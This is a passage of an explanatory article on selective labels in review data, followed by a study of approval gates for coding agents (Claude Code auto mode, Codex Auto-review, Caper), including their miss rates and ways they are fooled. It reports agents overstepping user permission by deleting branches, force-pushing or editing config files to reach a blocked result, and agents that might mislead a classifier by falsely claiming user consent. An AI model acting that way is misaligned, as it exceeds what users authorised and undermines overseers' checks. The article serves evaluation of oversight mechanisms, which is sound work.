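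The noise also differs between agents. Projects rejected 46% of pull requests from Devin and 29% of those from OpenAI Codex, so a router trained on rejections would treat Devin's work as far riskier. But in the sample, only 24% of Devin's rejections were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. If the sample is representative, about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's were clear failures. Also counting every unexplained rejection as a failure would raise these figures to about 25% and 24%. Most of the gap in rejections therefore seems to come from how projects handled the requests, although the two agents also worked on different projects.

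A request can also be merged after the agent's first attempt failed. In 15.4% of the 364 merged requests in the sample, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's comments or the reviewer added code. A log that records only "merged" would show the agent's first attempt as a success. Peralta and colleagues did not study companies' private projects, so the findings may not apply to them.

People who override a machine's decision can make it worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. A router trained to treat every override as proof of an algorithmic error would learn many of the judges' mistakes.

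### Claims that nobody reviewed

The insurer has no review outcome for the 95,000 claims the router passed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, describes this situation, in which people's past choices determine which cases have a known outcome. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Released defendants are not a random sample, because judges try to release those who will return.

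A model trained on such records answers a narrower question than its owner intended. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, express the difference as two probabilities, which for the insurer are:

P(wrong | claim) and P(wrong | claim, reviewed)

The insurer wants to estimate how likely a claim with certain features is to be wrong, but it can only measure this for claims that the router or a person picked for review. The error rate among those claims can differ greatly from the rate among all claims with the same recorded features. For example, if handlers pull a file for review when a customer sounds distressed on the phone, and the log doesn't record this, the reviewed claims will contain more errors than unreviewed claims with the same recorded features.

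De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that receives over 15,000 calls a year. A worker decides whether each call needs investigation. The county can use every call to train a model that predicts this decision, but it knows whether a child later entered care only for the calls it investigated. Outcomes recorded for only some cases are called selective labels. In simulations of a similar setting, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) finds that selective labels did not change a model of the human decision but weakened every model that used outcomes, especially a learning-to-defer model. The insurer is worse off than the county because most of its claims lack even a human decision.

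Missing labels also make a router's recall look higher than it is. Doctors call this verification bias. If only patients with a suspicious scan have a biopsy, the hospital never counts most of the cancers that the scan missed. Suppose the insurer's reviewers recognised every error they saw, and a tenth of the customers with an undetected error appealed. The insurer would know of 1,800 errors from review and 20 from appeals, for an apparent recall of 98.9%, when the true recall is 90%. For high-impact errors, it would know of 10 from review and 3 from appeals, for an apparent recall of 77%, when the true recall is 25%.

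Without further assumptions, the reviewed claims are very weak evidence of the overall error rate. The 1,800 known errors put the rate at no less than 1.8% of the month's decisions. If every unreviewed decision were wrong, it would be 96.8%, and nothing in the review log rules this out.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a similar weakness. It included only sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged each group, and the comparison would be misleading if the rates differed. For example, if the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 4% of auto mode sessions, there would be about 6 flagged sessions with such harm per 10,000 manual sessions and about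 10 per 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result.

### How a blind spot lasts

The insurer retrains its router on labels from the claims that the previous version sent to review. Suppose the first version gives low scores to refusals of emergency housing, and only 30 of the 3,000 refusals like claim B go to review. If 1% of the 3,000 are wrong, there is a 74% chance that all 30 reviewed refusals are correct. In that case, the new router learns only from correct refusals. It scores the category even lower and may send none of these claims to review the next month, so there would be no new evidence to raise the score.

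The problem gets worse if the insurer fills in the missing labels by marking every unreviewed claim as correct. If reviewers check 300 of the 3,000 refusals and find 3 errors, the error rate among reviewed claims is 1%, but the recorded rate would be 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. If the router then cut reviews to 30 a month, reviewers would find an error in only about one month in four, and the recorded rate would fall to about 0.01% on average.

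Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove that such a loop can eventually send nearly all patrols to one area, even when another has almost as much crime. In their model, one police officer patrols two areas. Past incidents are represented by balls in an urn, with a different colour for each area. Every day, the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols depends on the starting balls and on chance. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of patrols in the area with the higher rate approaches 100%.

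The researchers also simulated two areas of Oakland, using estimates of drug use. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the area with the higher estimate, but the urn model ended up sending all of them there.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. Their effect depends on how much weight they have in the data. For areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives these results:

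| Weight of residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the 11% area |
|---|---|
| 100% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 0% | 100% |

The correct share is 52.4%. Appeals serve the same purpose for the insurer, but they will do little to correct the router if few customers appeal.

The loop arises because the urn counts incidents without adjusting for how often the officer visited each area. Dividing each area's incidents by its visits would reveal the rates of 10% and 11%, as long as the officer kept visiting both. For the insurer, this means recording how many claims of each type reviewers check, and making sure they keep checking some of every type.

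### Random review

The most reliable way to keep the number above zero is to review some claims at random. Each month, the insurer could send reviewers a random 500 of the 95,000 claims that the router passes. Every passed claim would then have a known 0.53% chance of review, whatever its score. Judges and lenders can't collect random labels so easily, because they would have to release defendants or make loans at random to see what happened. For the insurer, random review adds only the cost of the reviews and a small chance that a reviewer changes a correct decision to a wrong one.

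Errors are scarce among the passed claims, so a draw of 500 would contain about one error of any kind, and a high-impact error would turn up about once every six months. The insurer can learn more by giving some categories a higher chance of review, provided it records the chance it used. If it reviewed a random 300 of the 3,000 refusals like claim B, the sample would contain about 3 of the 30 wrong refusals.

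*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* studies when the later benefit of such labels justifies collecting them. In its simplest case, the best strategy is to collect labels freely at first and more selectively as they accumulate. An insurer whose policies, customers and AI models keep changing would need to continue some random reviews indefinitely, because old labels stop describing current claims.

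### Weighting the reviewed claims

Reviewing some claims more often than others distorts the totals, but the insurer can correct for this if it knows each claim's chance of review. It counts each reviewed claim as 1/*π* claims, where *π* is the probability that the claim went to review. This is inverse-probability weighting. The estimated number of errors is:

Σ *y*/*π*

The sum covers every reviewed claim, and *y* is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose the insurer reviews all 2,000 carpet disputes and a random tenth of the 3,000 refusals of emergency housing.

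| | Claims | Chance of review | Reviewed | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet disputes | 2,000 | 100% | 2,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Refusals of housing | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 5,000 | | 2,300 | 603 | | 630 |

The unweighted error rate is 603 out of 2,300, or 26%. The weighted rate is 630 out of 5,000, or 12.6%, which is the true rate in this example. The insurer can use the same weights in training, so that each reviewed refusal of housing counts ten times.

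Ensign and colleagues fix their policing model by discarding records instead of weighting them. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, the model drops 90% of the incidents they find in the first area and 10% of those in the second. If crime rates are equal, it keeps the same number from each. In simulations, this corrected the shares of patrols, but the model discards most of its data.

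Weighting fails when a group of claims has no chance of review, because the data then contains no claims from that group to weight. A router with a fixed threshold creates this situation by sending every claim above the threshold to review and none below it. Every reviewed claim then has a weight of 1, so weighting changes nothing. A very small chance of review is also a problem. If the insurer reviews one refusal in 1,000 and happens to find an error, that claim adds 1,000 errors to the estimate.

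De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to fill in the missing outcomes in settings like the hotline. If their model estimates a less than 5% chance that a worker would have a call investigated, they treat the workers' judgment as correct and add the call to the training data as harmless, then weight the rest. This helped in a partly simulated test, where a model trained only on observed outcomes had learned nothing useful about the calls that workers confidently dismissed. It made no difference to overall performance on the real data. The method also assumes that consistent experts are right, but they may share a misconception. The insurer can't use it on passed claims because no expert decided them. If the insurer treated the router's low scores as correct instead, the router would keep missing the same errors.

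Weighting also fails if something missing from the records, like the distressed phone calls, influenced both the selection and the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors makes predictions inaccurate and evaluations misleading. For its exact estimates, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that the recorded facts account for the selection and that every type of case has a real chance of being labelled. Both conditions hold by design when a computer draws claims at random and logs the probabilities. If people chose the cases instead, the insurer has to estimate the probabilities and can't verify that it has recorded everything relevant.

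Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method called contraction to compare a model with human decision-makers when some of the people's reasons are unrecorded. It relies on some people being more lenient than others. Suppose the insurer assigned claims at random to two offices, and one reviewed 10% of its claims while the other reviewed 5%. A new router could choose half of the claims that the first office reviewed, which already have labels, to match the second office's 5% rate. If it finds more errors per 1,000 claims than the second office did, it is the better selector. But this test covers only claims that one office chose to review, so it can't reveal errors that both offices ignore.

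### Second opinions and expert test sets

Random review and weighting can correct for bias in which claims get reviewed, but they don't correct the reviewers' mistakes. If handlers overlook the same fire clause throughout a random sample, the insurer will get an unbiased estimate of how often handlers object, but that estimate won't count the errors they missed.

A second reviewer can catch some of these mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors independently, both will miss 4%. If they miss errors for the same reason, such as a misleading summary at the top of the file, the figure could stay close to 20%. A second reviewer also adds little when both barely read the cases. Two people who each miss 86.4% of dangerous commands would both miss about 75%, even if their mistakes were independent.

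Agreement between reviewers can therefore be misleading. Peralta and colleagues had two people classify each pull request independently. For rejections, their Cohen's kappa was about 0.90, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is good evidence that they applied the categories consistently. But Beck and colleagues note that agreement can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same AI suggestion. The insurer should have the second handler decide the claim without seeing the system's proposal or the first handler's answer. It should also allow "unclear" as an answer, as Peralta and colleagues did, so that guesses don't enter the data as facts.

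The insurer could get its most reliable labels by building a test set. Senior handlers would take a random sample of claims, phone the plumber where necessary, and record the right decision and the harm that a wrong one would have caused. Ordinary records can't replace this work. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that label bias can't be detected from the data alone, because a real difference between groups and a biased label can look the same, and that checking almost always requires experts in the field. The insurer must keep these claims out of training, or the router could score well on them by memorising the answers.

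Such a test set is expensive and goes out of date when policies change. It will also contain few serious errors. A random sample of 500 of the month's claims would have only about a one in five chance of including a high-impact error.

Cases with known answers can also measure the reviewers. By placing a known dangerous command in front of each tester, Anthropic's study showed how many such commands people stop. An insurer that did the same with claims could correct its totals. If reviewers change a share *q* of decisions, correct a share *r* of wrong ones and spoil a share *s* of correct ones, the true error rate among the reviewed claims is:

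(*q* − *s*) / (*r* − *s*)

The insurer's reviewers changed 1,536 of 5,000 decisions, or 30.72%. With *r* at 80% and *s* at 3%, the formula divides 27.72 by 77 and gives an error rate of 36%, which matches the 1,800 errors. The formula is unreliable when reviewers miss most errors. If they reject 3.1% of all actions, including 13.6% of dangerous ones and 3% of safe ones, it estimates that 0.9% of actions are dangerous. If they reject 2.9% of safe actions instead, the estimate roughly doubles to 1.9%. Even when the formula gets the total right, it doesn't show which approvals were mistakes.

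### Waiting for the outcome

Appeals and incidents supply labels that don't depend on a reviewer's attention. An appeal that succeeds after a handler approved the refusal is especially useful, because it reveals a mistake that both the system and the handler made. Successful appeals against refusals that nobody reviewed show the insurer which mistakes its router failed to send for review.

These labels take time to collect. De-Arteaga and colleagues waited two years after each call to see whether the child had entered care. If the insurer's customers have six months to appeal, and it treats last month's decisions as correct because nobody has appealed yet, the newest claims will look safer than they are. The insurer should leave them unlabelled until the appeal period ends, or estimate from older claims how many appeals are still to come. Either way, a router trained on appeals will be slow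 to learn about a new kind of error.

The lack of an appeal after six months is also weak evidence that a refusal was correct. Some customers don't know that the refusal was wrong, and others give up. A family that has lost its home has a strong reason to appeal but may have no time to assemble the documents. If people with high-impact errors appeal less often than people with disputed carpet claims, a router trained on appeals will learn to send reviewers more carpet claims.

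Reviews also keep some outcomes out of the record. When a handler pays a claim that the system would have refused, the customer has no reason to appeal, so the insurer never learns what the refusal would have led to. If the insurer trained a new router only on appeals, the claims that handlers correct most reliably would look safe, and the router would stop sending them to review. The insurer therefore has to keep the handler's correction as the label for those claims, even though the correction may be wrong.

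## Approval gates in coding agents

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers found that people who approve a coding agent's commands miss most of the dangerous ones, so their approvals are weak protection and weak training labels. An approval gate checks each proposed action in their place. Anthropic's Claude Code has one called auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex has one called Auto-review. In both, a general language model applies a written policy, so neither gate needs a log of past reviews to learn from. Unlike the insurer's router, both can also refuse an action without involving a person.

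### Auto mode, from command to verdict

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of an action that auto mode should stop. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine.

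Many steps in such a session run without review by a model. Claude Code immediately runs actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. It suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let almost any code past the gate. It also exempts edits to files inside the project folder, because checking them would slow down routine coding. Anthropic argues that users can review these edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

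Everything else, including the command to delete the branches, goes to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. A fast first filter, instructed to block if in doubt, gives a one-word answer. The action runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the model reads the same material again, reasons step by step and gives a final verdict.

The classifier's policy has four levels, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. Hard rules, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, block an action whatever the user wants. Softer rules block destructive actions such as a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Listed exceptions can lift a soft block, and the user can lift one only by describing the exact action. For example, a user can authorise a force-push by asking the agent to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean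 up the repo".

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because an agent could use them to mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Leaving out the output helps protect the classifier from attacks that reach the agent through files and web pages. In Anthropic's tests, adding both kinds of text made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

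The drawback is that the classifier can't check many facts. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic reported in August that the classifier now receives some of the missing context, such as the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the process ends instead. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt anyone.

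### What the second filter costs

Anthropic published three tests of the classifier in March 2026. The table shows its error rates with the first filter alone and with both.

| Test set | Type of error | First filter alone | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

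The second filter reduces false alarms on ordinary work from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it raises misses on the 52 overeager actions from three or four to about nine.

Whether the second filter is worth adding depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in a million actions the second filter would prevent about 81,000 false alarms and let through about 104 additional dangerous actions. It would be worth adding if a miss did less harm than about 780 false alarms. Since a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry, that may be true when the agent deletes a test file, but not when it deletes a customer database. A company could use both filters for routine work and have a person review any action on live systems that the first filter flags.

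The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is small because it includes an action only if Claude attempted something dangerous in a real session and somebody noticed. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, so the test has the same blind spot as the insurer's review log. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate on overeager actions could also differ considerably from 17%.

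In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent proposes a force-push. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treats approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

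In terms of the cost rule, the classifier estimates the harm correctly but underestimates the chance that the action is unwanted. The user knows whether they meant to allow a force-push, so a router trained to defer could usefully ask them. But auto mode's second filter can only allow or block the action, and if it allows it, the user is never asked.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can read files, edit the project folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. It must ask for approval to do anything outside these limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that sends this request to a second agent instead of the user. The sandbox stays the same, and actions inside it run without review.

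The reviewing agent reads more than Anthropic's classifier does. It gets a shortened transcript that includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates and the output of its commands, but not its private reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, but rarely does. It could therefore check where a job name came from. However, it also reads the main agent's own account of events, and Anthropic found that including such accounts made its classifier worse. That result may not hold for a different model and policy.

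When the reviewer refuses a request, Codex must find a safer alternative or ask the user, and may not pursue the same result by another route. Codex stops after three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that the action doesn't run if the reviewer takes too long or gives an unreadable answer.

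Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example based on OpenAI's own use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |
| All actions | 10,000 |

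Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests to leave the sandbox, while Auto-review interrupted someone for only 3. OpenAI calls these figures illustrative and notes that the proportions depend on the work and on how a company sets up the sandbox. For comparison, the insurer's router sends 500 of every 10,000 claims to people.

OpenAI also tested the reviewer on synthetic overeager actions, such as sending data to the wrong place or weakening security settings. The reviewer refused 90.3% of them, but this figure covers only actions that reach it. If a third of an agent's harmful actions took place inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't see them, it would catch only about 60% of all harmful actions. The sandbox limits how far such harm can spread, but an agent can still ruin the files it is allowed to edit.

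Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but the test counts all user approvals as correct, including careless ones. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and say it should not be treated as a guarantee of security.

### An independent stress test

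Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that leave unclear what the agent is allowed to do. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of task: cancelling computing jobs, deleting stored files, deleting branches and restarting services. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. For each prompt, they specified what the agent was allowed to change. In one task, the agent could cancel a single job but had to leave others with similar names running.

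The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The counts below follow from the rates that Ji and colleagues report.

| What the gate did | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Exempted a file edit from the classifier | 51 | 42 |
| Classifier allowed the action | 64 | 47 |
| Classifier blocked the action | 27 | 22 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

The gate let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%). Of those 115, 51 (44%) were file edits that the classifier never checked.

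The agent made many of these edits because the usual command was missing. When it couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it edited the project file that listed them, which caused 49 of the 78 misses on that task. Ji and colleagues argue that Anthropic's reason for exempting edits is weaker when a project file controls a live system, as is common in cloud infrastructure. Version control can restore the file, but it can't restore data that a server deleted after reading the changed file. A user who leaves the agent running for hours may also review the edit too late.

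The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked and 32% of the authorised ones, so its blocks did not indicate which actions exceeded the user's permission. If it had also checked the 51 edits and blocked them at the same rate, it would still have missed about 70% of unauthorised actions overall.

The classifier seems to have relied on how drastic a command looked. It often flagged bulk deletions but rarely flagged a command that deleted a single branch belonging to someone else. Catching that command requires information about who owns the branch, which the classifier usually doesn't receive. Its miss rate for unauthorised actions fell from 88% in the low-risk settings to 75% in the high-risk ones, but its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%.

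Some features of the test may have made the gate look worse. The environments were synthetic and lacked some commands, which pushed the agent towards file edits. The agent also retried blocked commands one at a time, and each retry could count as another false alarm. A Claude Opus model judged which actions were authorised, though it agreed well with a person on a sample of 50. Ji and colleagues tested the April 2026 version and warn against applying their figures to ordinary use.

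### Why 17%, 81% and 7% are not comparable

In August, Anthropic published a third miss rate for auto mode, 7%. It comes from a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic worked with for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared those that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with additional attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

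| Miss rate | Who measured it | What the gate had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions that someone had noticed |
| 81% | Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 unauthorised actions on unclear requests, including exempt file edits |
| 7% | Apollo Research, for Anthropic, by August 2026 | Synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic had used to improve the gate |

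The miss rates of 81% and 7%, measured four months apart, don't show how much auto mode improved, because the tests used different actions as well as different versions of the classifier. Anthropic says that Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that the 7% should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic. An obviously malicious action may be easier to recognise than a well-meant deletion that goes slightly beyond the user's request.

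The same gate can have very different miss rates depending on the mix of actions in the test set. If a gate missed 5% of blatant overreach and 70% of cases in which permission is unclear, its miss rate would be 18% on a test set with one unclear case in five, and 70% on a set made up entirely of unclear cases. To know which figure is closer to its own risk, a company has to look at how its staff phrase their requests and where its agents make changes.

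How often agents overreach also matters. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes overreach as an authorisation problem, because an agent can complete the task and still do damage that the user never agreed to. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, reports on a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks. When the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code did nothing outside those limits. Without that statement, it took unrequested actions in 17.1% of cases. (This figure is unrelated to the gate's 17% miss rate.) Stating the limits in the prompt may therefore prevent many of the actions that a gate would otherwise have to catch, although the review suggests that the agent may be responding to the statement rather than working out the limits from the task.

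### Rules about danger and rules about permission

A more precise policy can help a gate detect dangerous actions. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 24 models on synthetic agent actions. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells such a gate. Most of the models were decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each question without writing text. Beno first wrote each rule as a one-sentence definition, such as one for permanently deleting data, and then added examples of actions that the rule does and doesn't cover.

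Agent Approve chose the model Jev 1.14 for its product. With the definitions alone, Jev detected 89.3% of the hazards and needlessly interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%). With the examples, it detected 98.2% and interrupted 12 (4.8%). All 23 models in this comparison detected more hazards with the examples. Here a clearer policy increased detection and reduced false alarms, whereas in many routers catching more errors means more false alarms.

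A gate's false alarms need to be counted per action because small error rates on individual rules add up. With the short definitions, Jev wrongly applied a rule only about 2.5% of the time, but it checked 23 rules for every action. If those mistakes were independent, 44% of harmless actions would have triggered at least one rule. The real figure was lower because false alarms tended to fall on the same actions.

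The gains may be smaller in practice. Language models wrote and labelled the test cases, and the labels followed the same detailed boundaries that the examples explained. A model given only the short definition could be marked wrong for reading a rule reasonably but more narrowly. Jev's detection rate also rose from 84.6% to 95.6% on 320 later cases, which suggests that it did more than fit the first set of scenarios. However, the same process produced the labels for those cases.

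Beno's main test also left out the user's request, so it measured whether a model can tell that an action deletes data, not whether the user wanted the data deleted. Anthropic's classifier had already recognised the danger in most of the misses it examined, so better rules about danger would probably not prevent those misses.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests permission directly with 50 scenarios. Each scenario keeps the operation the same and changes only the evidence of authorisation. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden once a manager withdraws it. Each scenario has two allowed versions and two forbidden ones, so a gate that always blocks refunds gets half of the refund versions wrong.

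Of the eight gates tested, two judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another, Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, allowed every authorised request but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. The two perfect scores show that a model can apply rules about permission when it has clear written evidence, but in a coding session the only evidence may be a remark such as "clean up the PR".

Jing and colleagues also show that a gate can block an action without judging it. When they asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a detailed structured answer, the gate blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. The system blocked the other 58 by default because the model failed to give a usable answer. The same gate completed only 10 of the 80 authorised requests. Forcing the model to use a valid format raised that to 71, and the gate still blocked every forbidden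 request.

Both Codex and Claude Code block an action when the reviewer returns no usable verdict. Blocking is the safer default, but a company that counts every block as a danger averted will overestimate how well its gate judges actions. Anthropic keeps these failed reviews out of Claude Code's list of recent denials, which makes them easier to tell apart from real refusals.

A second automatic reviewer can also make a gate worse. On 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, the larger Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. When Jing and colleagues required a second model, GPT-OSS Safeguard, to agree to each approval, it blocked the wrong approval but also rejected 171 authorised requests. Those refusals might be acceptable if the one wrong approval could destroy a company's records, but that many may lead users to turn the gate off.

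### Judging a command by its effects

An approval gate that checks only a command's text can't always predict what the command will do. For instance, "make clean" follows instructions in a project file, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate called Caper that runs the command before deciding whether to approve it.

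Caper first saves a snapshot of the sandbox. It then runs the command with the network switched off, withholds the output from the agent, and records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and whether it tried to connect to anything. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If the model rejects it, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

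In one test, the user asked the agent to run a database migration. The agent's command would also have deleted three tables, and Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver rejected the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 development tasks that can lead to harm such as a leaked password. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a gate that blocks the safe version has raised a false alarm.

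| Gate | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode with a substitute classifier model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode figures do not describe the product that Anthropic ships, because Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Caper used the same model, and both gates supervised an agent from a third company. This makes the comparison fairer, but Anthropic's own model might have done better or worse. The first and third rows also come from an agent program other than Claude Code. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, harm fell to 10.0% of the SABER tasks and 6.9% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks.

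A further test suggests that the observed effects were what let Caper's approver clear harmless commands. Without the report, the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When the approver had to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the share of safe twins blocked stayed at 61.8%. With the observed effects, that share fell to 1.0%.

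The sandbox added about half a second to each command that Caper allowed. The main limitation is that Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. A message to a customer or a change to a remote database can't be undone, so Caper has to stop these before they leave the sandbox and judge the attempt. A program could also behave differently once it has a network connection. Caper checks only shell commands, so it would not check the direct file edits that caused many of the misses in the test by Ji and colleagues.

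The insurer could use the same idea for decisions that affect many customers. Before it applied a new reading of a policy clause, it could test the reading on a copy of its claims and list the payments that would change. A reviewer could see from the list that 400 families would lose emergency housing, which might not be obvious from the wording of the clause.

### From option to default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that this applies to every plan, and that a session starts in manual mode if auto mode is selected but unavailable. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend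 the default to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Users can still choose another mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

Anthropic bases its case for the change partly on the comparison of flagged sessions. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for was less than half as common in these sessions with auto mode as with manual approval. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come from account holders who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for harm and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant a score of at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

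This comparison is also unreliable because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems manually. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will involve more work on live databases, where a mistake is more likely to be severe. Auto mode could then have the lower rate even if it stopped no more harmful actions than people did. Anthropic did not assign users to modes at random, which would have avoided this problem.

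The new default's effect on users' safety also depends on what they did before. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and almost any gate is an improvement for the users who ran them. Anthropic said in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request.

A company can use different approval arrangements for different actions. Anthropic's documentation describes rules that always require a person's approval for certain commands, such as those that send code to a shared server, while auto mode handles the rest. These rules apply before the classifier, so they work even when the classifier would have misjudged what the user consented to. But a simple rule checks only how a command begins, so it can miss the same command when the agent writes it differently. For a firmer check, Anthropic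 recommends a small program that inspects the whole command before it runs.

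## Evidence from breast-cancer screening

The errors an approval gate misses are hard to count, because nobody may notice the damage. In breast-cancer screening, a cancer that radiologists overlook often keeps growing until the woman finds a lump and sees a doctor. Doctors call it an interval cancer if it is diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of her last screening. Cancer registries record these cancers, so researchers can count many of those that a router let through.

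The vocabulary differs from that of machine learning. In screening, "recall" means calling a woman back for further tests, and the share of cancers found is the sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

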